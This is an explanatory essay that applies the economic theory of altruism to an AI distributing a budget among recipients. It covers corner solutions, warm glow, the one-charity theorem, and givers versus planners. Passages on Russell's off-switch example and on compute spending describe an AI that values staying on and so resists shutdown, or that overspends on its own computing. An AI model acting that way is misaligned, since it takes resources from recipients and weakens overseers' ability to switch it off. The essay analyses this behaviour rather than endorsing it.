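# Budget constraints, interior optima and corner solutions for an AI that maximizes others' welfare

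## The economic model of an altruist with a budget

In economics, an altruist is someone who cares about another person's welfare as well as their own. In the standard model, the altruist has a limited amount of money, can spend it on their own consumption or give some to the other person, and picks the split they value most. Economists have used the model to study gifts within families, bequests and donations to charity, and how these change when a government redistributes money first.

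An artificial intelligence whose only objective is to make others better off still has to divide a limited budget, which may be money, computing time or a stock of medicine. Whatever it gives to one person it can't give to another. It has no meals or rent to pay for, so it has no reason to keep anything for itself. The economic model of an altruist was built for people who give away part of what they could consume. Whether it also fits an agent that consumes nothing depends on the role that the altruist's own consumption plays in the model.

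### One altruist and one recipient

The model needs only two people, an altruist and a recipient. A *welfare function* describes how well off a person is with each amount of resources. The altruist consumes c and gets welfare u(c) from it, while the recipient has resources x and welfare v(x). *Marginal welfare* is the extra welfare a person gains from one more unit of resources, written u′(c) for the altruist and v′(x) for the recipient. Economists usually assume that welfare functions are *concave*, meaning that marginal welfare falls as resources grow. For example, the first hundred dollars buy food, while the thousandth hundred buys something the person would barely miss.

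The altruist chooses the division that maximizes

u(c) + αv(x)

where α is the weight the altruist puts on the recipient. At α = 0 the altruist is selfish. At α = 1 the recipient's welfare counts exactly as much as the altruist's own. The first part of the sum, u(c), is the *own-consumption term*.

The *budget constraint* is the limit on what the altruist can give. Suppose the altruist starts with M, the recipient starts with R, and the altruist gives t, where 0 ≤ t ≤ M. The altruist then has c = M − t and the recipient has x = R + t. The constraint depends on who owns the money as well as how much there is to divide, since the altruist may give away their own money but may not take the recipient's. Ownership is easy to overlook, and in some cases it determines the outcome.

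### From Edgeworth to Becker

The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth (1881) wrote down essentially this objective in *Mathematical Psychics*, while studying how two people bargain. His bargainers are normally self-interested, but if they feel some sympathy for each other, as members of a household do, each maximizes his own utility plus α times the other's. Edgeworth called α the coefficient of effective sympathy. He observed that as both bargainers' coefficients grow, the range of bargains they might settle on narrows towards the one with the greatest total utility.

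Edgeworth put the idea less formally in an appendix to the book. He described a temperate region between the "frozen pole of egoism" and full utilitarianism, which counts everyone's happiness equally. In this region a neighbour's happiness "counts for a fraction", and he expected the fraction to shrink with social distance. He also supplied the assumption of concavity by postulating that pleasure rises at a decreasing rate as the means of pleasure increase. He based this on everyday experience and on experiments by psychologists of his day on how sensation grows with the strength of a stimulus.

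Economists then largely neglected the matter for ninety years. According to Gary Becker's *A Theory of Social Interactions* (1974), a few of them, including Pigou and Irving Fisher, put other people's circumstances into utility functions around 1900 but did not develop the idea. Becker traced his own interest to a study of discrimination, in which he had put the race, sex and other characteristics of employees, customers or neighbours into people's utility functions. For a later study of philanthropy, he put the living standards of poorer people into the utility functions of richer ones. In the 1974 article, published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, he developed this approach into a general theory.

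Becker's central step was to treat the recipient's consumption as something the altruist buys. He defined the altruist's *social income* as their own money plus the value to them of what the recipient already has. When the altruist makes a transfer and making it costs nothing, social income is the sum of the two incomes. An altruist with 100 who gives to a recipient with 50 therefore faces the same kind of problem as a shopper dividing 150 between two goods, and ordinary consumer theory applies.

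The model only covers altruists who value the recipient's own utility and so want for the recipient whatever the recipient wants, as the economist David Friedman points out in *The Economics of Altruism*. A parent who wants what is good for a child, whatever the child would prefer, doesn't fit. Becker handled such cases separately, as concern for particular "merit" goods such as housing or education. Even then, an earmarked gift often works just like cash, because the recipient cuts their own spending on the good and uses the money elsewhere. The earmark only matters once the recipient has cut their own spending on the good to zero.

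### When the giving stops

Consider an altruist about to hand over one more unit. The unit costs them u′(c) in welfare of their own and brings αv′(x) in recipient's welfare as they value it. If the gain exceeds the cost, they give the unit. But each unit given makes the next one dearer, because the altruist now has less, and also less useful, because the recipient now has more. Giving stops when the two sides meet:

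u′(c) = αv′(x)

This rule applies to an *interior allocation*, a best division in which every person considered receives something. Here the altruist keeps some of their money and gives some to the recipient.

Sometimes even the first unit isn't worth giving. If, before any gift,

u′(M) ≥ αv′(R)

then the altruist keeps everything. This is a *corner solution*, a best division in which at least one person receives the least the constraints allow. An inequality replaces the equation because the altruist has run into a limit. They would gladly keep moving money towards themselves, but they have already cut the gift to zero and can't go below it. There is a corner at the opposite end too, where the altruist gives away everything, and it requires u′(0) ≤ αv′(R + M). Human givers seldom get near it, since someone with nothing left values the first unit very highly.

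If the first unit isn't worth giving, no later unit will be, because both welfare functions are concave. Checking the first unit is therefore enough to tell which case applies. Friedman adds that the altruist may care less about an extra bit of the recipient's happiness as the recipient gets happier. This would also make later units less worth giving, but a model with a fixed α leaves it out.

Suppose, for example, that both welfare functions are logarithmic, u(c) = ln c and v(x) = ln x. Marginal welfare is then one divided by the person's resources, so doubling what someone has halves the welfare they gain from the next unit. The interior rule becomes 1/c = α/x, or x = αc, so the altruist gives until the recipient has α times as much as the altruist.

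Suppose the altruist starts with 100 and the recipient with 50. With α = 0.3, giving the first unit lowers the altruist's utility by 1/100 = 0.010 through their own money and raises it by 0.3/50 = 0.006 through the recipient's, so the altruist gives nothing. With α = 0.8, the loss is the same but the gain is 0.016, so the altruist gives 16.7. That leaves the altruist with 83.3 and the recipient with 66.7, where the loss and gain from giving another unit both equal 0.012. The altruist gives only if α is above 0.5, the ratio of the recipient's starting money to the altruist's.

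| Weight α | Altruist and recipient start with | Gift | Altruist and recipient end with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 and 50 | 0 | 100 and 50 |
| 0.8 | 100 and 50 | 16.7 | 83.3 and 66.7 |
| 1.0 | 100 and 50 | 25 | 75 and 75 |
| 0.8 | 90 and 60 | 6.7 | 83.3 and 66.7 |
| 0.8 | 80 and 70 | 0 | 80 and 70 |

In the first row, the recipient keeps 50 only because the ownership part of the budget constraint bars the altruist from taking any of it. If the altruist with α = 0.3 could divide the whole 150 at will, they would keep 115.4 and leave the recipient 34.6, taking 15.4 from a person whose welfare they care about. Becker remarked that an altruist who is already giving would change nobody's consumption even with dictatorial power over the family's money. That is true of the altruist with α = 0.8 but not of the one with α = 0.3, who isn't giving.

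A person who gives nothing can still care about the recipient, and Becker's accounting includes this concern. At the corner, Becker values the recipient's resources at a shadow price, which is what one more unit in the recipient's hands is worth to the altruist in units of their own money. For α = 0.3, the shadow price is 0.006/0.010 = 0.6, so the recipient's 50 adds 30 to the altruist's social income, although no money changes hands.

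*A Dynamic Model of Altruistically-Motivated Transfers* (Barczyk and Kredler, 2011), a later paper on families, uses the same logarithmic form for two people who can save and make gifts to each other over time. Barczyk and Kredler note that altruism limits how unequal an efficient outcome can be. For a single giver and a single recipient, the limit is that the recipient never ends up with less than α times what the giver consumes, and at α = 1 the two consume the same amount.

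The interior solution is simpler when the recipient starts with no money. In an example from *Altruistic preferences*, part of CORE Econ's free online economics course, Anil wins 10,000 rupees in a lottery and his neighbour Bala wins nothing. Anil's utility is his own money raised to the power 0.7, multiplied by Bala's money raised to the power 0.3, so he keeps 7,000 rupees and gives Bala 3,000. Taking logarithms and dividing by 0.7 turns his preferences into the form used above, with α = 3/7, or about 0.43. He would split a prize of any size in the same proportions. A completely selfish Anil would keep all 10,000 rupees, which is a corner solution.

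Anil's weight of 0.43 is below the 0.5 needed for any gift when the altruist has 100 and the recipient 50. So Anil, who gives 30 percent of his winnings to Bala, who won nothing, would with the same preferences give nothing to a neighbour half as rich as himself. The size of a gift is therefore a poor guide to how altruistic the giver is. In the logarithmic model, any positive weight guarantees Bala a gift, because marginal welfare grows without limit as a person's resources approach zero. Welfare functions of other shapes don't guarantee this.

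### Moving the money beforehand

Suppose a tax takes 10 from the altruist and gives it to the recipient before the altruist decides how much to give, leaving them with 90 and 60. The altruist with α = 0.8 then gives 6.7 instead of 16.7. The tax replaces 10 of the voluntary gift, and the two still end up with 83.3 and 66.7.

This is Becker's neutrality result. As long as the altruist is giving something, the best division depends only on the total, and a prior transfer doesn't change the total. Becker concluded from this that if a government borrows today and taxes the next generation to repay the debt, parents who were planning bequests will leave larger ones and cancel the effect.

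Redistribution in the recipient's favour does change the outcome if it pushes the altruist to the corner, where they give nothing, or if they are already there. If the tax moves 20 rather than 10, the altruist has 80 and the recipient 70, which is 3.3 more than the altruist would have chosen for the recipient. The altruist can cut the gift to zero but can't take the 3.3 back, so the recipient keeps it. The altruist with α = 0.3 was already giving nothing, so any amount moved from them to the recipient raises the recipient's total by that full amount.

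A result related to neutrality concerns incentives. Suppose the recipient can do something that costs them 5 and raises the altruist's income by 10. Even a selfish recipient gains by doing it, because the total rises from 150 to 155, the altruist increases the gift, and the recipient ends with 68.9 instead of 66.7. This is the "rotten kid" theorem, a name that Becker credited to the Barro family. One sufficiently generous member gives even selfish members of a family a reason to maximize the family's combined income. Friedman stresses that no reward or punishment is involved. The altruist needn't know who caused the change, since the larger gift follows from the new incomes alone. The same mechanism also insures the recipient. If they lose 10 through bad luck, they end up only 4.4 worse off, and the altruist absorbs the other 5.6.

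Donations to charity offer a test of this model, because pure altruism among donors implies that a government grant to a charity should displace private donations dollar for dollar. Most of the studies that the economist James Andreoni reviews in *Charitable Giving* (2007) find little displacement, often close to none. Payne argued in 1998 that such estimates tend to be too low, because donors also vote for the officials who approve the grants, so public and private money tend to favour the same causes. Using her own method, she estimated displacement at around 50 percent. Andreoni and Payne later found that charities cut back their fundraising after they receive a grant, which suggests that some of the drop in donations comes from reduced fundraising rather than from donors adjusting their gifts in response to the grant.

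Even the higher estimate is only half of what neutrality requires. A related prediction fits the data even less well. If donors cared only about the total a charity receives, each would be tempted to leave the giving to others, and in a large economy only a tiny share of people would donate. By Andreoni's figures, almost 70 percent of American households report giving. These tests involve thousands of donors who don't know one another. Becker's model may fit a parent and child better, because there is only one giver and one recipient.

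### Warm glow

Andreoni's explanation is that people also get something out of the act of giving. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, lists social pressure, guilt, sympathy and a desire for a "warm glow" as motives besides concern for the recipient, and "warm glow" has become the name for all four. Andreoni (1989), in *Giving with Impure Altruism*, had already developed the model as an alternative to theories in which neutrality holds, and applied it to charity and to transfers between generations.

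In the notation used here, warm glow adds a term w(t) that depends on the size of the altruist's own gift:

u(c) + αv(x) + w(t)

The new term, w(t), represents what the giver gets from giving, so it is self-regarding, like u(c), even though it looks altruistic. The stopping rule becomes u′(c) = αv′(x) + w′(t), so the altruist gives more than concern for the recipient alone would justify.

If w(t) is 0.1 times the logarithm of the gift, the earlier altruist with 100, a recipient with 50 and α = 0.8 gives 27.9 instead of 16.7. If a tax first moves 10 from the altruist to the recipient, the gift drops to 21.3. It falls by 6.6, rather than the 10 that pure altruism would produce, so the recipient ends up with 3.4 more. Neutrality fails because the altruist gets no warm glow from money transferred through the tax, which makes the tax an imperfect substitute for a gift. Warm glow can also move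 someone from a corner solution to an interior one. The altruist with α = 0.3, who gave nothing before, now gives 14.3.

Becker had rejected a similar idea, the conventional approach of his day, which treated a donation as one more good the donor buys, regardless of the recipient's situation. He objected that it gave no reason for donations to fall when recipients grow richer, and he cited Schwartz's study of American giving between 1929 and 1966, which found such a fall. The warm-glow model also treats the gift as a good in its own right, but it keeps the recipient's welfare in the objective, so Becker's objection doesn't apply. The theory is vaguer, though, because almost any level of giving fits some choice of w. Survey or tax data can't easily separate the motives that w combines, which is one reason economists have turned to experiments on giving.

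### The large-charity objection

A different problem arises when there are many recipients. Friedman, in *More on Altruism*, credits it to Howard Margolis. Suppose you earn $100,000 and give $10,000 of it to the Red Cross, which divides the money equally among ten thousand people. You are an altruist of Becker's kind, so you stop giving when another dollar of your own consumption is worth as much to you as another dollar donated. Then you get a $10,000 raise. If you kept it all, your last dollar of consumption would be worth less to you than before, so you give some away. But another $1,000 adds only ten cents per recipient, which barely changes how much they need the next ten cents, so a donated dollar is still worth almost as much to you as before. You keep giving until your own consumption is almost back where it started, and nearly the whole raise goes to the Red Cross.

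Friedman invites his readers to supply the mathematics, and the logarithmic model does so quickly. Suppose each of N recipients starts with R, and the donor puts the weight α on each of them. The stopping rule still says x = αc for every recipient. The total to be divided is M + NR, so

c = (M + NR) / (1 + Nα)

and out of each extra dollar of income the donor keeps 1/(1 + Nα). With one recipient and α = 0.8 that is 56 cents. Now take Friedman's donor and let each recipient have $9,000 of their own. To make a gift of $10,000 the right choice, α must be about 0.1. With ten thousand recipients, 1 + Nα is about 1,001. Out of the $10,000 raise the donor keeps about ten dollars.

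Friedman says people don't behave like this, and the measurements support him. In the model, a 10 percent raise roughly doubles the donation, so the income elasticity of giving (the percentage change in donations for each percent of extra income) is about 10. Measured elasticities are much lower. Becker expected an elasticity above 1 and found support in Taussig's estimates from 1962 data, which ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 across income groups. According to Andreoni, most researchers had come to accept a lower range by 1995, 0.4 to 0.8, though he regards the true value as still unsettled.

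A donor with the same weights as Friedman's and an income of $2.5 million would live on about $92,400 and give away 96 percent. Americans who earn more than that give about 4 percent, according to tax data that Andreoni reports. Giving over time points the same way, but it is weaker evidence than the elasticities. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Charitable Giving*, find that Americans gave around 2 percent of their disposable income throughout the four decades from 1970, with a low of 1.7 percent and a high of 2.4 percent. Under Becker's model, rising incomes among donors should have pushed that share up, but rising incomes among recipients should have held it down.

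Warm glow deals with the problem fairly well. If it is the only motive and takes the logarithmic form, Friedman's donor keeps giving a tenth of their income and sends $1,000 of the raise to the Red Cross. Andreoni reports Ribar and Wilhelm's theoretical result that in a large economy warm glow must be the main motive for giving the last dollar, because others already provide so much. On this account, people's marginal giving to big charities is mostly for their own satisfaction.

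The pure model fails badly as a description of donors, but this counts less against it as a description of what a consistent altruist would do. Someone who valued ten thousand strangers at a fixed rate, and who noticed that an extra donation hardly reduces their need, would have no reason to stop after giving away the first $1,000 of the raise. A designer who gives a machine this objective can't count on it to hold back the way people do.

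The example also isolates the effect of the own-consumption term. With one recipient, giving slows both because the recipient's need shrinks and because the altruist's own need grows. With ten thousand recipients, the value of a donated dollar barely falls, so the donor stops only because their own sacrifices get more painful. They stop when their consumption is down to about $90,000, whether they earn $100,000 or $110,000. Warm glow can't limit giving in this way, because as long as a bigger gift feels better, it is a reason to give more.

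The recipient's shrinking need also cannot stop the giving on its own. In the example with 100 and 50, each further unit is worth less to the recipient as the gift grows, but its value never reaches zero. The altruist therefore stops only if giving also means losing something it values, which in this model is its own consumption, u(c). Without this term, the altruist gives away all 100, whether the weight is 0.3 or 0.8.

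## What remains of the model when the altruist consumes nothing

Without u(c), an altruist with a single recipient gives away its whole budget M at any positive weight α, so the optimum is always the corner where it keeps nothing.

With several recipients there is a real decision again. Suppose person i already holds Rᵢ and gets a gift tᵢ, which leaves them with xᵢ = Rᵢ + tᵢ. The AI chooses the gifts that maximize

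a₁v₁(x₁) + a₂v₂(x₂) + … + aₙvₙ(xₙ)

where aᵢ is the weight on person i and the gifts can't add up to more than M. If the last unit did more good with one recipient than with another, moving a unit between them would raise the total. So in the best division

aᵢvᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ for everyone who gets a gift, and aᵢvᵢ′(xᵢ) ≤ λ for everyone who doesn't.

When the altruist consumes nothing, the multiplier λ is the amount that one more unit of budget would add to others' total welfare. In Becker's model, the giver gives up some of their own consumption to make a gift, whereas here the gift uses resources that would have benefited the next-best recipient.

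In *The Value of Limited Altruism*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1998) study a version of this that they call the pure distribution problem. A group divides a fixed amount of one resource among a fixed set of people, including itself, in any way it chooses. They call the group perfectly altruistic if it counts everyone's welfare equally. Removing such an altruist from its own calculation makes little difference. If four people with the same logarithmic welfare function share 120 units and one of them is the altruist, each gets 30. If the altruist needs nothing, the other three get 40 each.

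An AI with no interests of its own can still weight other people unequally. Suppose it divides 180 among its operator, a customer and an outsider, all with logarithmic welfare, at weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.2. They get 100, 60 and 20. If a designer raises the customer's weight to 0.9, the weights look fairer on average and the division becomes 85.7, 77.1 and 17.1. But the unweighted sum of welfare falls from 11.70 to 11.64, because the outsider, who already had the least, gets less. Blackorby and colleagues prove that in the pure distribution problem, raising the lowest weight or lowering the highest always increases total welfare. Raising a weight in between can increase or decrease it.

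### Which of the old results survive

The AI's resources are still scarce, and the rule of equal marginal values still applies, now among the recipients. Neutrality also holds, more exactly than it does among people, because the AI gets no warm glow from giving that would make a tax an imperfect substitute for a gift. If a government moves 10 from the AI's budget to one recipient, the AI gives that recipient 10 less, provided it was going to give them at least 10.

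The incentive behind the rotten kid theorem weakens as the number of recipients grows. Suppose a recipient can again spend 5 of their own to add 10 to the AI's budget. If n people with the same welfare function all receive gifts, each gets an equal share of the total, so the recipient who made the effort gains 5/n. That is 5 with one recipient but 0.005 with a thousand, which any small inconvenience would outweigh.

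Unlike Friedman's donor, an AI has no consumption of its own to protect, so it gives away its whole budget, whether that is $1,000 or $1 billion. A designer who wants it to keep a reserve has to write the reserve into the constraints.

Warm glow also drops out of the model if it depends only on the total given, because the AI gives everything anyway. Warm glow from each separate gift would still affect how the AI divides its resources, favouring many small gifts over a few large ones. A company could produce something similar by accident if it trained an AI on the thanks of individual users.

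Finally, an observer can no longer judge the altruist's concern by its sacrifice. Someone who skips dinner to feed a neighbour shows something about how much they care, but an AI that consumes nothing would give away its whole budget even at α = 0.001. An observer can only infer from its gifts how it weights recipients against each other. If two recipients have the same logarithmic welfare function and the AI gives to both but leaves one with twice as much as the other, it gives that recipient's welfare twice the weight.

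### Machines with no interests of their own

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines of roughly this kind. Usually, people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. Russell thinks this is unworkable outside the laboratory, because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. He puts forward three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*: the machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences, it is uncertain at first what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

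Russell compares this with an employer who has to give an employee some incentive to do the job. Unlike the employee, the robot "has no interests of its own". He also reports a result from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that a robot uncertain about human preferences never loses by letting a person switch it off.

A small example shows why the missing own-consumption term matters. Suppose a robot can take an action with an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot first lets the person decide, and the person knows which case it is and switches the robot off in the bad one, the average is 8. Now suppose the robot also places a value of s on staying on. Asking still gains the person 4 on average, but it carries a 20 percent chance of losing s, so the robot asks only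 if 0.2s is less than 4, which means s is below 20.

Russell's first principle doesn't settle the weights. He leaves open how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person. The difficulties include how to treat the preferences of evil people and the wish to be better off than others, and how to compare one person's preferences with another's.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, distinguish two cases that are easy to confuse in this problem. An AI is *directly aligned* if it pursues its operator's goals, and *socially aligned* if it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. With a directly aligned AI, the own-consumption term returns, because the operator must pay for meals and rent. If the operator is the altruist with 100 and α = 0.3, the AI gives nothing to the recipient with 50. In theory, an AI run by a perfect altruist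 would be socially aligned. But Korinek and Balwit warn that an altruist who misjudges what society wants, or fails to notice that it has changed, becomes a dictator.

*On pure altruism* (Dziewulski and Woźny, 2026) models altruism more abstractly, without welfare functions. It describes an altruist, called the parent, by how their preferences respond to those of another person, called the descendant. The parent is a mapping from the descendant's preferences to the preferences on which the parent acts. The parent may also have core preferences, which decide whenever the descendant is indifferent.

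One parent is more altruistic than another if the descendant, whatever they want, always likes the first parent's choices at least as much as the second's. A parent is altruistic if they are more altruistic than someone with the same core preferences who ignores the descendant. Dziewulski and Woźny prove that this is equivalent to obeying the Pareto principle, which means that when the parent's core preferences and the descendant's agree, the parent follows them.

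The *conformist*, who adopts the descendant's preferences, is at the top of this ranking. Russell's machine would be a conformist if it served one person and had learned exactly what that person wanted. Other altruists become more altruistic by moving further from their core preferences, but a machine that is indifferent between all outcomes, apart from what the person wants, has no core preferences.

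Having no interests of its own isn't enough to make a machine helpful. A machine that is indifferent to everything, including what the person wants, also meets the definition of an altruist. Deleting u(c) produces a helpful AI only if v(x) remains and has a positive weight.

The mapping gives another reason to be careful about inferring concern from gifts. Between two altruistic parents with the same core preference for money, the more altruistic one gives more. But a spiteful parent may also give a lot if a large gift would make the descendant feel guilty. Although Dziewulski and Woźny consider this unlikely in practice, it means we can infer little about concern from the size of a gift unless we know what the recipient wants.

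The theory's main limitation for an AI with many beneficiaries is that it models only one descendant. If two people want the same dose of medicine, an AI can't conform to both their preferences. Rankings alone don't determine who should get it, and putting numbers on them requires a further assumption. In an example from Dziewulski and Woźny, a parent gains 1 from option B and nothing from option A, then adds the descendant's utility. The descendant prefers A, but different utility scales can represent that same ranking. If the scale puts B half a unit below A, the parent picks B, and if it puts B two units below, the parent picks A.

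### Compute, energy and maintenance

In the model, something counts as the altruist's consumption only if the altruist values it for its own sake. Chips, electricity and repairs that an AI uses only to help others are running costs, like the petrol a food bank buys for its van. These costs belong in the budget constraint, and they are worth paying as long as they leave more for the recipients.

Suppose an AI has 100 to begin with and spends k of it on its own computing. More computing helps it find cheaper suppliers, which adds 12√k to what it can hand out. The recipients then get

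100 + 12√k − k

The first few units of computing bring in far more than they cost, but each further unit brings in less. The last unit brings in exactly what it costs when 6/√k = 1, so the AI spends 36 on computing and the recipients get 136, which is more than they would get if the AI spent nothing on itself.

If the AI also values computing for itself, it spends too much on it, because its objective again includes an own-consumption term, now for computing instead of meals. If it counts each unit of computing as worth an extra 0.25 of a unit in the recipients' hands, it keeps buying until 6/√k = 0.75, so it spends 64 and the recipients get 132. At an extra value of 0.4, it spends all 100 at the start and the recipients get 120.

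| Extra value the AI puts on a unit of its own computing | AI spends on computing | Recipients get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 136 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 132 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 120 |

An AI that values its own existence and one that doesn't can behave alike. *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, a summary of Russell's principles, describes a machine that attaches no value to its own existence but would still avoid damage, because a broken machine can't help anyone. The two behave differently when running the AI costs more than it adds to what the recipients get. If it costs 20 a month to run and adds only 15, an AI that values only the recipients' welfare will hand over what is left and shut down, while one that also values its own operation at more than 5 a month will keep running.

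Economic models of AI agents differ in how they treat the agent's own consumption. In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026), AI agents obtain utility alongside humans, so each AI has its own utility term. In the simulated worlds of *AI Agent Economics* (2026), experimenters can record an agent's energy use with or without letting it affect what the agent can do next. This makes energy a resource the agent uses up by acting, and leaves open whether the agent also values it.

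An AI may also have welfare that ought to count. An impartial objective would then include the AI as one more recipient, with the same weight as everyone else. This differs from giving the AI a special interest in itself, although in both cases some of the budget may go to the AI.

### Givers and planners

An AI that can only hand out its own budget is a *giver*. A *planner* can also take from one person to give to another, so it divides all the available resources. Both may have the same objective.

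Suppose an AI has 60 units to give to three people who hold 10, 30 and 80. With equal logarithmic welfare, a unit always does the most good for whoever has least. The AI therefore gives the first 20 to the first person, who then has 30, and splits the other 40 equally between the first two, who end up with 50 each. The third person keeps 80 and receives nothing. A planner who can also redistribute what people already hold would take 20 from the third person, so that everyone has 60.

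Now suppose welfare is linear instead, so that each extra unit adds 1 to the welfare of the first or second person and 2 to that of the third, however much they already have. The giver hands the whole pot to the third person, who was the richest to begin with. The planner does the same and also takes the 10 and the 30 from the others.

| Welfare functions and type of AI | First person | Second person | Third person |
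|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI acts | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Equal logarithmic, giver | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Equal logarithmic, planner | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Linear with slopes 1, 1, 2, giver | 10 | 30 | 140 |
| Linear with slopes 1, 1, 2, planner | 0 | 0 | 180 |

With logarithmic welfare, the giver is at a corner and the planner has an interior allocation, so whether the optimum is a corner or interior can depend on the constraint. The third person gets no gift because another unit is worth only 1/80 to them, compared with 1/50 to each of the others. With linear welfare, both the giver and the planner are at a corner. The giver's first two people still have their 10 and 30 to live on, but only because the AI isn't allowed to take them.

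The power to take also matters much less with logarithmic welfare than with linear welfare. In the logarithmic case, the giver raises the total by 2.12 and the planner by 2.20, so the giver achieves 96 percent of the planner's gain. In the linear case, the gains are 120 and 160, so a quarter of the planner's gain comes from taking. These figures assume that people's holdings are fixed. If people worked or saved less because they expected an AI to take the proceeds, the planner's advantage would shrink.

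In the logarithmic case, a larger pot can remove the difference between the giver's division and the planner's. Bringing the first two people up to 80 takes 120, so a giver with at least that much reaches the planner's division without taking anything. For the same reason, dictatorial power was of no use to Becker's altruist when he was already giving. In the linear case no pot is large enough, because the planner would still want to take the first person's 10 and the second person's 30.

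Many real tasks fall between the giver's and the planner's. An AI that awards grants for a foundation is a giver. One that reassigns hospital beds may be a planner for the beds, but it has no power over the patients' savings.

### Giving now or later

An AI can also invest its budget and give later. Human donors can do this too, but they have bills to pay in the meantime and eventually die. An AI has no natural deadline for giving, so a designer has to set one.

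Let r be the yearly return on money the AI holds and d the rate at which its objective discounts later welfare. Suppose welfare is linear, so that a unit always adds s to someone's welfare. A unit given today is worth s. The same unit held for T years is worth

s × ((1 + r)/(1 + d))ᵀ

If the return r is higher than the discount rate d, the discounted good a unit does grows the longer the AI holds it, so the AI postpones all giving to the last date. With a return of 5 percent and a discount rate of 2 percent, a unit given after twenty years does 1.79 times as much discounted good as one given now. Without a last date, the AI never gives, since waiting another year always looks better. If d is higher than r, it gives everything on the first day.

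With logarithmic welfare, the AI spreads its giving over time. Suppose it starts with 100 and can give today, in twenty years or both, to people who have nothing else at either date and can't save. At the same rates, it gives about 60 now, and the remaining 40 grows to about 107. If the recipients have their own incomes, growing by 4 percent a year, a unit will mean less to them later. The first unit is then worth only about 0.8 times as much if given in twenty years as if given today, so the AI has reason to start giving now.

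The case for waiting also depends on the AI being a better investor than the recipients. If they can earn the same 5 percent, they lose nothing by getting the money early, because they can invest it themselves. The risk of losing the money works like a higher discount rate. With a 4 percent chance each year that someone steals the money or shuts the AI down before it gives, waiting has a slightly lower expected value than giving now, even with linear welfare.

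Many economists and philosophers object to discounting people's welfare merely because they live later. For the pure distribution problem, where the pot doesn't grow and marginal welfare rises without limit near zero, Blackorby and colleagues show that less discounting always raises the undiscounted total. In more general problems with three or more generations, less discounting can raise or lower that total. When an AI faces linear welfare and a positive return, removing the discount raises the total but also removes a reason to give early, so everyone who lives before the last date gets nothing.

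### One charity or several

An AI with a small budget may give everything to one group even if everyone's welfare is concave. The economist Steven Landsburg made this argument about human donors in *Giving your all*, a 1997 column for Slate. He claimed that someone who gives small amounts and cares only about the recipients should support a single charity.

The mathematics is short. Let gᵢ be the good that one more dollar would do at charity i. If the donor's gifts are too small to change these values noticeably, the total good done is close to

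g₁t₁ + g₂t₂ + … + gₙtₙ

and the donor maximizes it by giving everything to the charity with the highest g. *The one charity theorem* states the result for any smooth objective in the limit of a small sum, and notes that exact ties are overwhelmingly unlikely. This is the same flatness that made Friedman's Red Cross donor give away nearly all of a raise.

Suppose two charities each help ten thousand people, all with the same logarithmic welfare function. People in the first group have $9,000 each, and people in the second have $9,100. A donor with $10,000 should give all of it to the first charity, because it would raise each person there by only one dollar and leave them well behind the second group. In this example, a donor is small enough to give to only one charity if they have $1 million or less, since closing the gap of $100 per person takes $1 million.

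Landsburg asks you to imagine that a stranger has just given $100 to CARE, a charity that fights hunger. You probably wouldn't respond by moving your own $100 to the American Cancer Society. By the same reasoning, giving your own first $100 to CARE is no reason to send your second $100 elsewhere. He suggests that people who split their giving enjoy being able to say that they gave to all those causes. An AI that doesn't feel this warm glow lacks that motive. In practice, giving small amounts to many causes is much more common than following Landsburg's rule (Econlib 2008).

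Landsburg rejects the usual argument that spreading the money is safer because nobody knows which charity is best. He says that each gᵢ is an expected value, so it already includes this uncertainty. If CARE is the best guess for the first $100, it's still the best guess for the second. This assumes that the donor isn't averse to risk. Lara Buchak has argued that risk aversion about welfare itself can be rational. Snowden (2015), in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences a good reason...*, replies that it isn't justified when the preferences are altruistic, and that a donor making a one-off choice should pick one charity.

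The post *Against Diversification* points out that one kind of caution, the wish to be sure of making a difference oneself, can even harm the recipients. Suppose that without a gift the recipients' welfare will be 0 in a bad year and 10 in a good year, with each equally likely. Charity A adds 5 in either year, for results of 5 and 15. Charity B adds 16 in a bad year and nothing in a good one, for results of 16 and 10. A donor who hates the thought of achieving nothing picks A. But B is better for the recipients, because each charity's two results are equally likely and B has both the higher worse result (10 against 5) and the higher better result (16 against 15).

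Uncertainty about the donor's whole method of estimation is harder to dismiss as a reason to split donations. *Pragmatic Bayesian diversification of giving* defends some splitting as similar to averaging over several models, though it calls the approach somewhat ad hoc. If the donor averages each charity's estimated value across models, one charity still has the highest value and gets all the money. Averaging the allocations the models recommend does produce a split, but it needs some justification beyond maximizing expected welfare.

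Felix Salmon, in *On giving to charity*, objects that Landsburg treats the total amount someone gives as fixed, when people who hear from a second charity may give more overall. The objection is reasonable for human donors, who can take the extra money from their own consumption, but it doesn't apply to an AI that already gives away its entire budget.

The best reason to support several charities is the size of a gift relative to the charity. *Philanthropic diversification* points out that a very large gift, or a gift to a very small charity, can reduce the value of giving more to that charity until another becomes the better choice. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, finds that the most persuasive reasons to diversify apply to large grant-making institutions rather than to typical individual donors. They therefore apply to an AI that manages a foundation's endowment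 more than to one that spends a few thousand dollars for a single user.

Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* says that if everyone followed Landsburg's rule, people would fund the best charity until it had no room for more money, then move on to the next. This works if later donors can see what earlier ones gave, but copies of one AI might all act at the same moment on the same information. In the example with the two groups, a thousand copies with $10,000 each would then send all $10 million to the first charity. Its recipients would rise from $9,000 to $10,000 each, while the others stayed at $9,100. A single donor with $10 million would have brought everyone to $9,550.

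## How the shape of welfare functions decides who gets a share

In the examples so far, logarithmic welfare has tended to spread an AI's budget and linear welfare to concentrate it. Both are cases of the problem from the previous section. To keep it simple, suppose that everyone starts with nothing, so that an AI divides a budget B among n people and person i ends up with xᵢ. It chooses the shares that maximize

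v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

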